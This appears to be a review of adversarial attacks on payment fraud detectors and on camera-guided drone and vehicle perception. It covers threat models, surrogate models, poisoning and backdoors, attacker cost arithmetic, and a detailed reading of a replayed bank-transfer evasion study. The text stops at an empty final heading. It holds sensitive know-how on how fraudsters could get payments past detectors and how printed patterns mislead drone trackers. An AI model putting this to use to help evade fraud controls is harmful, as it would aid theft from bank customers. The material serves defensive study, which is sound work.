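# Adversarial attacks on fraud detection and on drone and vehicle perception: threat models and evidence

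## How fraud detectors and drone perception work, and where they can be attacked

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model err. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data so that the model learns something wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists early examples of both, including the 2004 evasion of spam filters and the 2006 poisoning of a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two teams independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks.

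Banks and the makers of drones and cars all rely on models that somebody has a reason to fool. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to 4.2 billion euros in 2024, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. Camera-guided drones follow people for surveillance, border control and police work, and *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) also mentions stalkers and drones that carry explosives. What an attacker can achieve depends a good deal on the components around the model, so this section first traces one payment and one camera frame through their systems.

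### One payment through a bank

An online bank transfer reaches the bank as a short record of who is paying, how much, when, to which account in which country, and from which internet address. A card payment has a similarly small set of fields. These fields make up the raw transaction, which is the only thing a customer (or a thief posing as one) submits.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, describes five layers of control for card payments. First, the terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules, which investigators write by hand as if-then statements, then reject the most obvious fraud without using the customer's history. Both layers must finish within milliseconds, and a payment that passes them goes ahead. The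 remaining layers are scoring rules, a learned model and human investigators. Because the learned model in this design runs after the payment has gone through, it mostly helps get the card blocked before the next fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) describes other systems in which a simple learned model also runs during the payment, using only the raw fields and finishing within about a hundred milliseconds.

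A purchase of 450 euros may be routine for one customer and suspicious for another. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* describes telling fraud from normal use by raw fields alone as almost impossible. The bank's software therefore computes aggregated features, model inputs that combine several past transactions, such as the number of payments today or the average amount over 30 days. Nguyen and colleagues added 13 of these to the raw fields of a real card dataset. The score of a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, rose from 0.163 to 0.219 on a scale where 1 would mean catching every fraud without a false alarm.

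Aggregation also limits what a thief can do, because each payment changes several features at once. Suppose a customer has made three payments today, worth 150 euros in all, and a thief adds one of 450. This raises the day's count to four, its sum to 600 and its mean from 50 to 150. Splitting the theft into smaller payments would keep the mean down but raise the count further. Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, identify this as the main obstacle to borrowing attack methods from image recognition, because a method may compute an ideal set of aggregated features that no possible raw transaction would produce.

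The learned model turns the features into a risk score. Training sets its parameters to minimise its errors on past payments labelled as fraud or genuine. The bank then sets a decision threshold and treats transactions that score above it as suspect. Deng (2026) points out in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that in practice there are often two thresholds. Transactions with low scores pass, those with middling scores go to an analyst, and those with high scores are blocked automatically. For simplicity, the arithmetic here uses one threshold.

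A hypothetical bank processes 100,000 payments in a day, 500 of them fraudulent. It sends the highest-scoring 1% to review, and 480 of those 1,000 payments are fraudulent.

| | Sent to review | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Genuine payments | 520 | 98,980 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of all frauds that the detector catches, is 480 out of 500, or 96%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. More than half of the investigators' cases therefore concern honest customers, even though the detector misses few frauds. Accuracy, the share of all payments judged correctly, is a poor measure here, because this detector scores 99.46% and one that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

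To evade detection at this bank, a fraudulent payment only has to look less suspicious than the day's thousand most suspicious payments, 520 of which are honest. Even when nobody attacks the model, 20 frauds get through, so the evasion rate, the share of submitted frauds that the detector passes as legitimate, is already 4%. An attack experiment needs that baseline to show how much the attack raised the evasion rate.

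Real fraud is far rarer than 500 in 100,000. The EBA and ECB put fraud at 0.016% of card payments by number in the first half of 2024 and 0.014% in the second, or about 15 in 100,000. For credit transfers the figure is two or three in 100,000. If the invented detector kept its error rates (96% of frauds caught, about 0.5% of genuine payments flagged), a day with 15 frauds would produce about 14 correct alerts and more than 500 false ones, so precision would fall below 3%. Research datasets tend to contain a much higher share of fraud. Carminati and colleagues give 0.1% to 1% as the usual range, and they generated synthetic frauds up to about 1% for their own tests. Precision measured on such data is therefore higher than the detector would achieve on real payments. Recall and evasion rates at a fixed threshold are less affected because they are calculated only from the frauds.

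Investigators can check only a few alerts a day. For each one, they call the cardholder, mark the payment as fraudulent or genuine, block the card if necessary and usually look through its other recent transactions. In the real system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, only 1% of compromised cards were out of action within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority only after a week to ten days. Other frauds are discovered only when a customer disputes a charge, which can happen weeks later.

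The verdicts then become training data. Spending habits shift and fraudsters change their methods, so the bank has to retrain on labels of different ages. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore combines two models, one trained on investigators' recent feedback and the other on older, delayed labels, with an adjustable weight between them. The labels are also selective because, as Deng notes, the bank's own decisions affect which outcomes anyone observes. A fraud that no investigator reviews and no customer disputes may never be labeled as fraud.

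### One camera frame through a drone or car

A camera-guided drone or vehicle repeats a cycle many times a second. A neural network detects objects in the current image and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each one. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a cyclist in consecutive images is treated as the same cyclist. The system then estimates how far away the object is, plans a movement and sends commands to the motors or to the steering and brakes. A car has to do this for every vehicle, pedestrian and sign around it, while a drone that follows one person has a narrower task. Some cars also check the camera against radar or laser ranging.

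Xie and colleagues describe the usual architecture of such a drone as two nested control loops. The inner loop, in the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out navigation commands. The outer loop produces those commands from the camera images, and its core is single-object tracking.

Single-object tracking starts from a template frame, a reference picture of the chosen target. A neural network compares each new image, called the search frame, with the template and proposes candidate boxes. Each box has centre coordinates, a width, a height and a confidence score. The software takes the box with the highest confidence as the target's new location. Because the tracker selects the best match to the template, it does not need to classify the target, for example as a person.

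A single ordinary camera does not measure distance directly. The most common solution, according to Xie and colleagues, is to keep the box in the centre of the picture and at the same size as in the template. An object's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so a person who fills 200 pixels of the image's height at 10 metres fills 100 at 20. The drone flies forward when the box shrinks, backs away when it grows, and turns, rolls or changes altitude when it drifts off centre. The rule does not use a distance measurement, so an error in the size of the box causes an error in the drone's real distance from the target. Xie and colleagues attacked this weakness.

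The drone's movement also changes the next picture. A test is closed loop if the system's response changes what its sensors record next, and open loop if it doesn't, as when a tracker is given recorded video. In a closed loop, an attack that works in one frame may move the drone to a spot where the same attack fails, because whatever the attacker placed in the scene now appears larger and from another angle. Errors can also compound, with one wrong movement leading to the next.

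### Where evasion and poisoning enter

To evade a payment fraud detector, a fraudster chooses the raw transaction's amount, time or beneficiary so that the features computed from them, together with the customer's history, produce a score below the threshold. A bank insider who could write aggregated features directly into the system would have an easier job, but such attackers are much rarer.

The realistic way to evade a drone's camera-based perception is to alter the scene in front of the lens, because an attacker who could edit the digital image inside the drone would hardly need an adversarial attack. Most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible printed or displayed pattern computed to mislead a vision model. The resulting errors in detection or tracking then affect distance estimation, planning and control.

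Poisoning attacks target a model's training data. A fraudster could attempt one against a bank by submitting payments that, once labelled, may be used to train the next model. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, doubt that this works at scale, because even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to submit enough transactions to shift a model trained on a bank's enormous daily volume. However, they note that retraining can give the most recent data disproportionate influence, which would reduce the number of payments needed. The fraudster still can't choose the labels, which other people assign. NIST calls poisoning under that restriction clean-label poisoning.

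A person on the ground has no comparable way to influence the training of a drone's or car's model, unless the manufacturer trains it on footage from machines in use. An attacker could more plausibly poison a vision model by tampering with images or pre-trained components that its developer gets from outside sources. NIST warns that an attacker with modest resources could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use.

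A backdoor is a poisoning effect that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The classifier then misjudged any later image that contained the patch. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because performance on clean inputs can stay normal. The attack is demanding because the attacker must influence both the training data and the later input.

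An attack succeeds at the model level when one model gives a wrong output, such as a low score for a fraud or a misplaced bounding box, and at the system level when it changes what the whole bank process, drone or vehicle does. A blocking rule, an investigator checking the card for another reason, or the cardholder's complaint may still catch a fraud that received a low score. A tracker may lose its target for only a few seconds, until the operator selects it again. Many experiments measure only the model, and their results are best read as upper bounds on the same attack's effect on the system, except where errors compound in a closed loop.

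### What the attacker knows, and how to practise

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for instance which features a bank computes but not which model uses them. A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

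That ranking fits banks better than drones. Full knowledge of a bank's detector more or less requires an insider, such as the intern in Carminati and colleagues' example. Consumer drones are sold in shops, and Xie and colleagues justify their white-box assumption by noting that an attacker can buy the same model and reverse-engineer it.

An attacker who cannot inspect the target can train a surrogate, a stand-in model that predicts how the target will respond. He has full access to the surrogate, so he can use white-box methods to develop an attack on it and then try that attack on the real system. An attack transfers if it was made on one model and also succeeds against another. This happens because models that learn the same task tend to draw partly similar boundaries between classes. According to research that NIST cites, how often attacks transfer depends on how vulnerable the target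 is and how complex the surrogate is. A surrogate for a bank's detector also needs suitable transaction data, and its predictions are only as good as the data the attacker can collect.

### The fraudster and the physical attacker

A fraudster has the advantage that the values he enters reach the bank unchanged, so an amount of 417 euros arrives as 417 euros. But he controls only a few fields of the record. He cannot change the customer's past spending, and he cannot even observe some inputs, such as the recent number of frauds at a given terminal, which Lunghi and colleagues mention as a feature in use. How much of the rest he controls depends on the type of fraud. If he logs in with stolen credentials from his own computer, his internet address is new to the bank, whereas malware that hijacks a transfer on the victim's device uses the victim's own address and session. The EBA and ECB found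 that in more than half of fraudulent credit transfers by value, the fraudster had manipulated the payer, which leaves the customer's usual device and login in place.

A fraudster who probes a bank's detector gets slow and ambiguous feedback. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. That is a small number against an online image service, but against a bank, each query is a payment on a card the fraudster had to steal or buy. Even if a payment goes through, the card may be blocked three days later when an investigator reviews it, and the fraudster then has to guess which payment gave him away. The bank may also have retrained the model by then. Lunghi and colleagues observe that a fraudster with unlimited cards could avoid most of these problems by using each card once, but nobody has established how many cards would be enough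 in practice.

By contrast, a physical attacker controls the whole surface that carries the pattern, and can buy the drone, fly it over a field and see within seconds whether the pattern works. However, the attacker cannot control how the pattern appears to the camera. NIST lists viewing distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own limitations among the distortions that a physical attack must withstand, and the drone's pilot and the weather determine most of these during the attack. Xie and colleagues point out that people followed outdoors by a drone against their will have minimal control over their surroundings. They may also have only one chance to make the attack work.

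## What attackers are assumed to want, know and be able to do

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and cost. A success rate is hard to interpret without one, because the significance of fooling a fraud detector 90% of the time depends on whether the attacker had a copy of it or only a stolen login. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides a common vocabulary for goals, knowledge and capability. Carminati and colleagues had earlier adapted a similar scheme to banks.

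### Goals and capabilities

NIST distinguishes three attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to stop other people from using the system, for instance by triggering more false fraud alerts than investigators can work through. In a privacy compromise, the attacker extracts information about the training data or the model. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the model produce the predictions he wants. A fraudster who needs a payment to pass as genuine wants an integrity violation, as does someone who wants a drone to lose track of him. Either might start with a privacy compromise, since a copied model is a good surrogate for the original.

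The taxonomy also lists six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the inputs at the time of use, the model's parameters or the source code. He may also have query access, which lets him submit inputs and receive predictions. The sixth, label limit, is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels on the training data. An ordinary payment fraudster controls part of the input and has limited query access, since he never sees a risk score.

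The two schemes use the word "targeted" differently. For NIST, a targeted attack is one in which the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model gives. Carminati and colleagues use the term for an attack on a chosen customer or group of customers. A fraud detector has only two answers, fraud and genuine, so the attacker has no choice of wrong answers.

### What a fraudster would need to know

Carminati and colleagues write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, Θ = (D, X, f, w, H). D is the training data. X is the feature set, meaning the way the bank turns raw payments into model inputs. The learning algorithm, with the loss function it minimises, is f, and w stands for the trained parameters and settings. They added H, the victim's past transactions, to an existing scheme because a bank's aggregated features depend on them. Four kinds of attacker follow:

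| Attacker | D: training data | X: features | f: algorithm | w: parameters | H: victim's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box | unknown | known | unknown | unknown | one month |
| Black-box with data | known | unknown | unknown | unknown | known |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | one month |

Even the plain black-box attacker has a set of bank transactions for training a surrogate model, either an old leaked dataset or one from another institution. "Unknown" in the table refers only to the target bank's current system.

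The victim's payment history is the easiest thing for an attacker to get. A thief who has taken over an online account can read it there, and malware on the customer's device can record payments as they happen. One month of history was enough for the attack that Carminati and colleagues designed. In their data, that was a mean of 18 payments per victim and a median of 11. The thief also needs to know the balance and to notice if the customer makes a payment during the attack. Someone who has bought only a card number can't see the account's history, balance or new payments.

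Transaction data is much harder to get because banks rarely release it. Carminati and colleagues say their least realistic assumption is that the attacker has a dataset. The attacker could use data from another bank, though the researchers expect that to work less well.

A fraudster could make an informed guess at the features (X) and the algorithm (f), because published research draws on a limited stock of counts, sums and averages over a few standard time windows, and random forests do well in published comparisons. But he couldn't check the guess without inside help. No attacker can guess the parameters (w). He would have to get them from inside the bank or rebuild the model from the training data (D), features and algorithm, and his copy would become more out of date each time the bank retrained its model. A realistic outsider therefore has H, guesses at X and f, and lacks D and w. These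 gaps may matter less than they seem to, since Carminati and colleagues found that partial knowledge improved their attacks little.

The term "black-box" also covers two different kinds of attack, which *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares. A query-based attacker usually starts from a heavily altered input that already fools the target, then moves it back towards the original in small steps, checking the target's answer each time. A surrogate-based attacker prepares the attack offline and submits a single input. Itzhakev and colleagues point out that defenders can query their own model without limit, whereas attackers who fear detection want to make as few queries as possible. A test that allows thousands of queries without penalty therefore describes a bank's own security team better than it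 describes a thief.

### Why a small change is the wrong test for a payment

The usual definition of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. An altered version x′ of an input x is adversarial when the model misclassifies it and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ε is a small limit. The norm ‖x′ − x‖ₚ measures the size of the change. With p = 0 it counts how many values changed, with p = 2 it gives the straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it gives the largest single change. Every value in an image is a pixel level between 0 and 255, so a small ε more or less ensures that a person sees the same picture and would give it the same label. The norm is an imperfect measure even for images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which rotated copies of an image looked alike to people but were far apart under the norm.

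A payment record mixes euros, hours, countries and device types, which have no common scale. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether changing $200 to $201, or an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. They also doubt that the answer matters. A fraudster who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 and still gets through has made a large change and done the bank more harm. A small change can also alter what a record means. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, a change to one field that would justify refusing the loan.

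The norm also doesn't measure whether anyone could submit the altered record. The attacker cannot change some fields, such as a customer's date of birth. In the attack by Carminati and colleagues, the thief could freely choose only the amount and the time, because the money had to go to an account he could draw on. Other fields accept only certain values. For example, an amount must be positive and a country code must exist. Attack software can handle both constraints by leaving some fields unchanged and rounding others to the nearest legal value. Linked fields are harder to handle. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus card debt, so changing one of the three requires changing another.

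Aggregated features are an extreme case of linked fields. Take again the customer who has made three payments today totalling 150 euros, and suppose a thief adds one payment of *a* euros. The day's count becomes 4, its sum 150 + *a*, and its mean (150 + *a*)/4. The thief chooses only *a*, which fixes all three features. A method borrowed from image recognition treats them as independent numbers, and might return a count of 4, a sum of 600 and a mean of 60. Each value is legal, but no set of payments could produce all three, because 600 divided by 4 is 150. Adding seven payments totalling 450 euros would give that sum and mean, but the count would be 10.

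Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this in general terms. Software converts a real object, such as a program or a payment, into a list of numbers, and an altered list often cannot be converted back into an object. When an attacker changes the object to alter one number, other numbers change too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. They ask anyone who proposes an attack to specify four things: which changes to the real object are available, what must stay the same, whether the result looks plausible to a person, and whether it survives processing outside the model. For bank fraud, these could naturally be read as which fields the thief can edit, the requirement that the money reach the thief's account, whether the payment looks plausible to an investigator, and whether it gets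 past the blocking rules.

These conditions are hard to meet, but not always impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues met them for Android malware by transplanting code between programs, and evaded a respected detector with only minutes of computing per app. But a malware author can add code to a program with almost no drawback, whereas each extra payment a fraudster makes uses up the victim's balance and changes the counts again.

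### Looking right to a reviewer

Ballet and colleagues kept the requirement that changes be imperceptible, but defined it by what someone reviewing the data would notice. In their example, a bank customer puts false information in a loan application, which a loan officer may review. The officer will check the income carefully but hardly glance at less important fields, such as the number of pets in the paper's illustration. They therefore multiply the change in each field by that field's importance before taking the norm. An attacker who minimises this weighted norm makes large changes mainly in the fields the officer is least likely to check.

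The method fooled the model about 95% of the time on three of four public credit datasets and 86% of the time on the other. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of a standard image method, but smaller once weighted by each field's importance. However, the tests used a formula in place of a loan officer, measuring a field's importance by its correlation with the outcome. Ballet and colleagues kept each field within its observed range but did not check that the fields were consistent with each other.

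Itzhakev and colleagues think this last omission matters more than the size of the change. A body mass index that doesn't match the recorded height and weight reveals tampering, however small the edit. They predict each dependent field from the fields that influence it, adjust it to match, and then test whether the finished record looks unusual among genuine records of the class it is meant to pass for. This replaces expert judgment with a check that a computer can run on every record.

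Looking plausible helps a payment fraudster less than it helps a loan applicant. It can keep his payment out of the review queue, but if the payment is reviewed, the investigator calls the cardholder, who knows she didn't make it.

### What the attack costs and earns

Kireev and colleagues replace imperceptibility with the cost of each change to the attacker. Early theory on evasion also used costs, but most researchers switched to norms after the discoveries in image recognition. A cost-bounded attacker has a budget of ε dollars and looks for any feasible record x′ that fools the model with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where c is the cost of turning x into x′. Costs can differ by direction, since making an account look older may be more expensive than making it look newer, and they add up across fields. The defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low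 costs also resists one with higher costs.

A fixed budget still lets the attacker spend as much on a $20 fraud as on a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues therefore define the attacker's utility as gain minus cost, g − c, and assume he attacks only if this is at least a minimum profit τ. He will then spend up to g − τ, so he spends more on larger frauds. Some models they trained on home-loan data to withstand a fixed budget let a profit-seeking attacker earn more than an undefended model did.

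Kireev and colleagues' main model has gaps when applied to payments. It assumes that the attacker's edits don't alter the gain, so on card data he changes the card type, email domain and device type but not the amount. The thief in Carminati and colleagues' work does choose the amount. Kireev and colleagues report that relaxing their assumption made little difference. They also picked fields that don't depend on each other, which avoids the problem of aggregated features without solving it.

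A larger gap is that failure is free. Their attacker can query the model until he finds a record that passes, and only then commit the fraud. The average profits they report, roughly $10 to $125 per fraud on the card data, are averages over successes. They do mention that one could subtract an expected loss from detection. A thief who has to attempt the fraud to learn whether it works faces that loss every time, and his expected profit per attempt is

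pG − (1 − p)L − c

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds, G is what he gains if it does, L is what he also loses if it fails, and c is the cost he pays either way. For a payment fraud, G is the money he withdraws. L might include a frozen receiving account, the lost use of a stolen login and some allowance for prosecution, while c includes the price of the login.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the probability of success p is 80%, the gain from success G is 200 euros, the loss from failure L is 500 euros and the cost of each attempt c is 80 euros. The expected profit is 160 − 100 − 80 = −20 euros, so the fraudster loses money on average even though four out of five attempts succeed. To break even, he needs p to be at least (L + c)/(G + L), or about 83%. If G were 5,000 euros instead, he would make an average of 3,820 euros per attempt and could break even with p as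 low as 11%. The success rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether an attack is worthwhile. Larger payments also tend to look more suspicious, so raising G usually lowers p.

The evasion rate measured in experiments can be higher than p, because the bank or the customer may still stop a fraud that the detector passes. If the detector passes 80% of the frauds but the bank or the customer stops a quarter of those before the money is gone, p is 60%, and the 200-euro fraud loses 160 euros per attempt on average. The odds are lower still for a thief who needs several payments to succeed. Ten payments from one victim, each with an independent 90% chance of passing, all get through only 35% of the time. However, making more attempts spreads out the cost of building a surrogate. A surrogate that costs 20,000 euros adds 200 euros to c for someone who makes a hundred attempts and 2 euros for a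 group that makes ten thousand.

Most of the differences that Lunghi and colleagues describe between fraud detection and image recognition make p lower and c higher for a fraudster. Besides the price of cards and the delayed verdicts, they point out that a bank judges each card against its own history, so what a fraudster learns from one card may not apply to the next. Automatic checks also limit how quickly he can use any card, which undermines researchers' frequent assumption that an attacker works too fast for the model to change in the meantime. Someone attacking an image classifier can work on a stored picture for as long as he likes, but payments arrive in a stream, so a fraudster has to decide whether to act now without knowing what the customer will do next, and he can't take the payment back.

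### The assumptions behind a printed pattern

Threat models for visible patches mostly drop the norm limit on the size of the perturbation, since the attacker may change the covered area as much as he likes. They make other assumptions instead, and the reported success rate depends on how much freedom those assumptions give the attacker.

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can, and the ink, daylight and camera each alter the colours further, so a printed attack may fail if it was computed without allowing for these changes. Viewing distance and angle also matter, because a pattern covers a quarter as many pixels from 20 metres as from 10, and fewer still at a steep angle. A study must also say how big the pattern is and where the attacker may put it. NIST's examples include printed eyeglass frames worn against face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. Attackers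 control their own glasses, but anyone who notices stickers on a public road sign can remove them. Many studies also assume that the attacker has access to the same product as the target. The attacker could buy one, as Xie and colleagues suggest for drones, but this justifies the assumption only as long as the target runs the same software version.

Fooling an object detector is harder than fooling a classifier that gives one label to a whole picture. NIST notes that the attacker has to defeat the detector in many candidate boxes of different sizes.

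Attackers cope with changing views by using expectation over transformation. They simulate many views of a pattern at different distances, angles and brightness levels, and look for the pattern that causes the most error on average across those views rather than in a single photograph. The range of simulated views is an assumption about the attack. The average can also hide poor results at some distances. If a pattern works in 95% of views from under 10 metres and 15% of views from farther away, and three quarters of the simulated views are close ones, the average is 75%, but the pattern is little use against a drone that keeps its distance. In a closed loop, the drone's reaction determines the next view, which independently simulated views don't capture.

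The profit formula also works differently here, because L is the loss compared with not trying. A fraudster who doesn't try loses nothing, so L includes everything that goes wrong when he does. A person whom a drone is already following loses little if a patterned object he opens fails to work, unless he relied on it to take a risk he would otherwise have avoided. A success rate that would ruin a fraudster could therefore be good enough for him.

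### Whether to assume an attacker who knows everything

The main argument for white-box testing is that a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less and can make the same changes. NIST adds that researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Secrecy is also a fragile defence for a bank, because employees who know the system may leave.

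However, the reliability of the bound depends on how thorough the search for attacks was. A white-box attack may fail simply because it was a poor attack, and NIST stresses that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography has.

The objection to planning for such an attacker is that it can make detection less accurate. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank which overrates the threat will continuously raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary fraud, while one that underrates it is open to the first effective attack. Kireev and colleagues' results show how much accuracy can be lost under the most extreme defence, which is to hide from the model every field that the attacker could change. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% on the card data, where guessing would score 50%, and from 68% to 55.6% on the home-loan data, which is not much better than guessing.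 It barely changed for spotting automated Twitter accounts, so the loss has to be measured case by case.

There is also evidence that real attackers don't work this way. In a study summarised by NIST, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

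That finding counts against white-box tests that allow only small changes under a norm. Cropping or blurring a picture changes a great many pixels, so such a test would exclude it even if the simulated attacker knew every parameter. A simulated attacker with full knowledge can therefore still have fewer options than a real one. For a bank, it seems more important to get the attacker's capabilities right (which fields he can edit and how many attempts he can make) and to treat results that assume full knowledge as an upper limit on the damage. For a consumer drone, a study is most likely to overstate the attacker's power by assuming unrealistically good viewing conditions.

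## Evasion experiments on recorded bank and card transactions

Few researchers can attack a bank's live fraud detector, so most replay recorded payments. They train a detector on some months of data, insert invented fraudulent payments into a later month, and count how many the detector fails to flag. Carminati and colleagues published one of the most detailed replays in 2020, and later work has reused its data and measures.

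### One bank's transfers, replayed

The researchers had two anonymised sets of online transfers from a large banking group. The older set held 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers from 2012 and 2013. The newer one held 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Neither contained labelled frauds, because experts had already removed the ones they found. With help from the bank's specialists, the researchers invented frauds that imitate two common schemes: theft of login details and malware that hijacks a transfer.

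They attacked six detectors. Four were standard models: a neural network, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features), and two models that combine decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of those before it. The fifth was an active-learning system, which trains a random forest on analysts' verdicts on the most unusual payments. The sixth was BankSealer, the system the bank was using, which builds a profile of each customer's habits and ranks new payments by risk. All six were trained on payments from October to January and tested against the attacks in February. Each flagged the 1% of payments with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's analysts could inspect.

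The attacker trained a surrogate and submitted only the frauds that it classified as legitimate. He came in the four versions described earlier, from black-box to white-box, and followed one of three plans:

| Plan | Victims | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 payments of €2,500 per victim | 80 | €4 million |
| 10 payments of €10,000 per victim | 160 | €16 million |
| 5 payments of €15,000 per victim | 320 | €24 million |

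Each plan contains 1,600 frauds. The plans differ in total amount, although the paper describes the totals as equal, so the sums stolen under different plans can't be compared directly.

### Three rates that have to be read together

The injection rate is the share of the planned frauds that the surrogate approves and the attacker therefore submits. The evasion rate counts only the frauds he submits. The attack detection rate is the share of attacked customers for whom the detector flags at least one fraud. These are the results for the black-box attacker, with each detector's recall on ordinary synthetic frauds for comparison:

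| Detector | Recall before attack | Evasion rate, 20 payments | Attack detection rate, 20 payments | Evasion rate, 5 payments | Attack detection rate, 5 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
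| BankSealer | 11.5% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

Under the 20-payment plan, the random forest passed 63% of the submitted frauds but raised an alert on 93% of the victims. The surrogate had approved 58.5% of the plan, so the attacker made about 12 payments per victim, any of which could trigger an alert. If each payment had passed or failed independently, there would have been an alert on more than 99% of the victims. The observed 93% suggests that frauds on the same account tended to pass or fail together.

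Which rate matters more depends on what the bank does after the first alert. If an investigator calls the customer and blocks the account, the remaining payments never happen, but the evasion rate still counts them. Under this plan, the attacker stole 650,507 euros from customers protected by the random forest. At 2,500 euros each, that is about 260 payments, or 28% of the roughly 940 he submitted. The most likely explanation for the gap between 28% and 63% is that the sum includes only payments made before the first alert on each victim, although the published formula doesn't contain such a rule.

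With five payments, the random forest had fewer chances to detect the fraud, and the attack detection rate fell to 68%. A thief would then have a 32% chance of completing the fraud against one customer without an alert, and about a 3% chance of doing so against three in a row. Carminati and colleagues consider this too risky for a real criminal.

The paper's abstract reports evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some of the full results are lower. The evasion rate against the active-learning system was 54% in the 20-payment test above and only 45% when the attacker had the bank's own training data. The rate against the random forest was 52% in one grey-box test.

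### What the detectors missed before anyone attacked

The random forest missed 3.8% of ordinary synthetic frauds without an attack, so an evasion rate of 63% is a large deterioration. Logistic regression missed more than half even without an attack.

BankSealer missed 88.5% of the ordinary frauds but only 75% of those designed to evade a detector under the five-payment plan. The researchers had tuned the other detectors on their synthetic frauds, but they could not tune BankSealer and kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated transactions from foreign countries as suspicious. Carminati and colleagues take its results as a sign that deployed systems aren't ready for clever attackers. However, its recall was already low before the attack, which suggests more simply that the settings didn't suit these frauds. The results are also weak evidence of how the bank's whole process performed,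 since its analysts had presumably chosen those settings for the frauds they were seeing.

Even for the well-tuned detectors, the baseline is only approximate, because the attack frauds differed from the ordinary synthetic ones in their amounts and number as well as in having passed the surrogate's filter. The results include no run of the same plans without that filter, so they don't show how much of the evasion came from machine learning and how much from the detectors' unfamiliarity with these plans.

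### What more knowledge was worth

Partial knowledge of the target helped attackers surprisingly little. Across the three plans, the black-box attacker evaded the random forest at rates of 63%, 60% and 62%. The rates were 57%, 57% and 59% for an attacker with the target's training data, and 65%, 52% and 65% for one who knew its features. Results against the neural network also changed little. The clearest exception was the active-learning system, where knowing the features cut the attack detection rate under the ten-payment plan from 83% to 49%, but the surrogate in that test also approved fewer frauds, so part of the gain may come from stricter screening.

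One reason for the small differences may be that the black-box attacker's surrogate was trained on the older dataset, which held more than half a million transfers from the same bank. The experiment therefore tested whether an attack carries over from one period to another within one bank, not whether an attacker could succeed with data from a different bank.

The white-box attacker used the bank's own detector as his surrogate and submitted only payments he already knew would pass. His evasion rate of 100% and attack detection rate of 0% against all six systems therefore follow almost by definition. The share of planned frauds he could submit is more informative. Under the five-payment plan, he could submit 97% of them against logistic regression, for 23.2 million euros, but only 32% against the random forest, for 7.7 million.

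Under that plan, the black-box attacker stole 8.1 million euros from customers protected by the random forest, more than the white-box attacker did. He submitted about twice as many frauds, and some that the white-box attacker would have held back got through. The white-box losses are therefore the losses to an attacker who knows everything and takes no risks, although the paper treats them as a bound on what the bank could lose.

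### What happens outside the file

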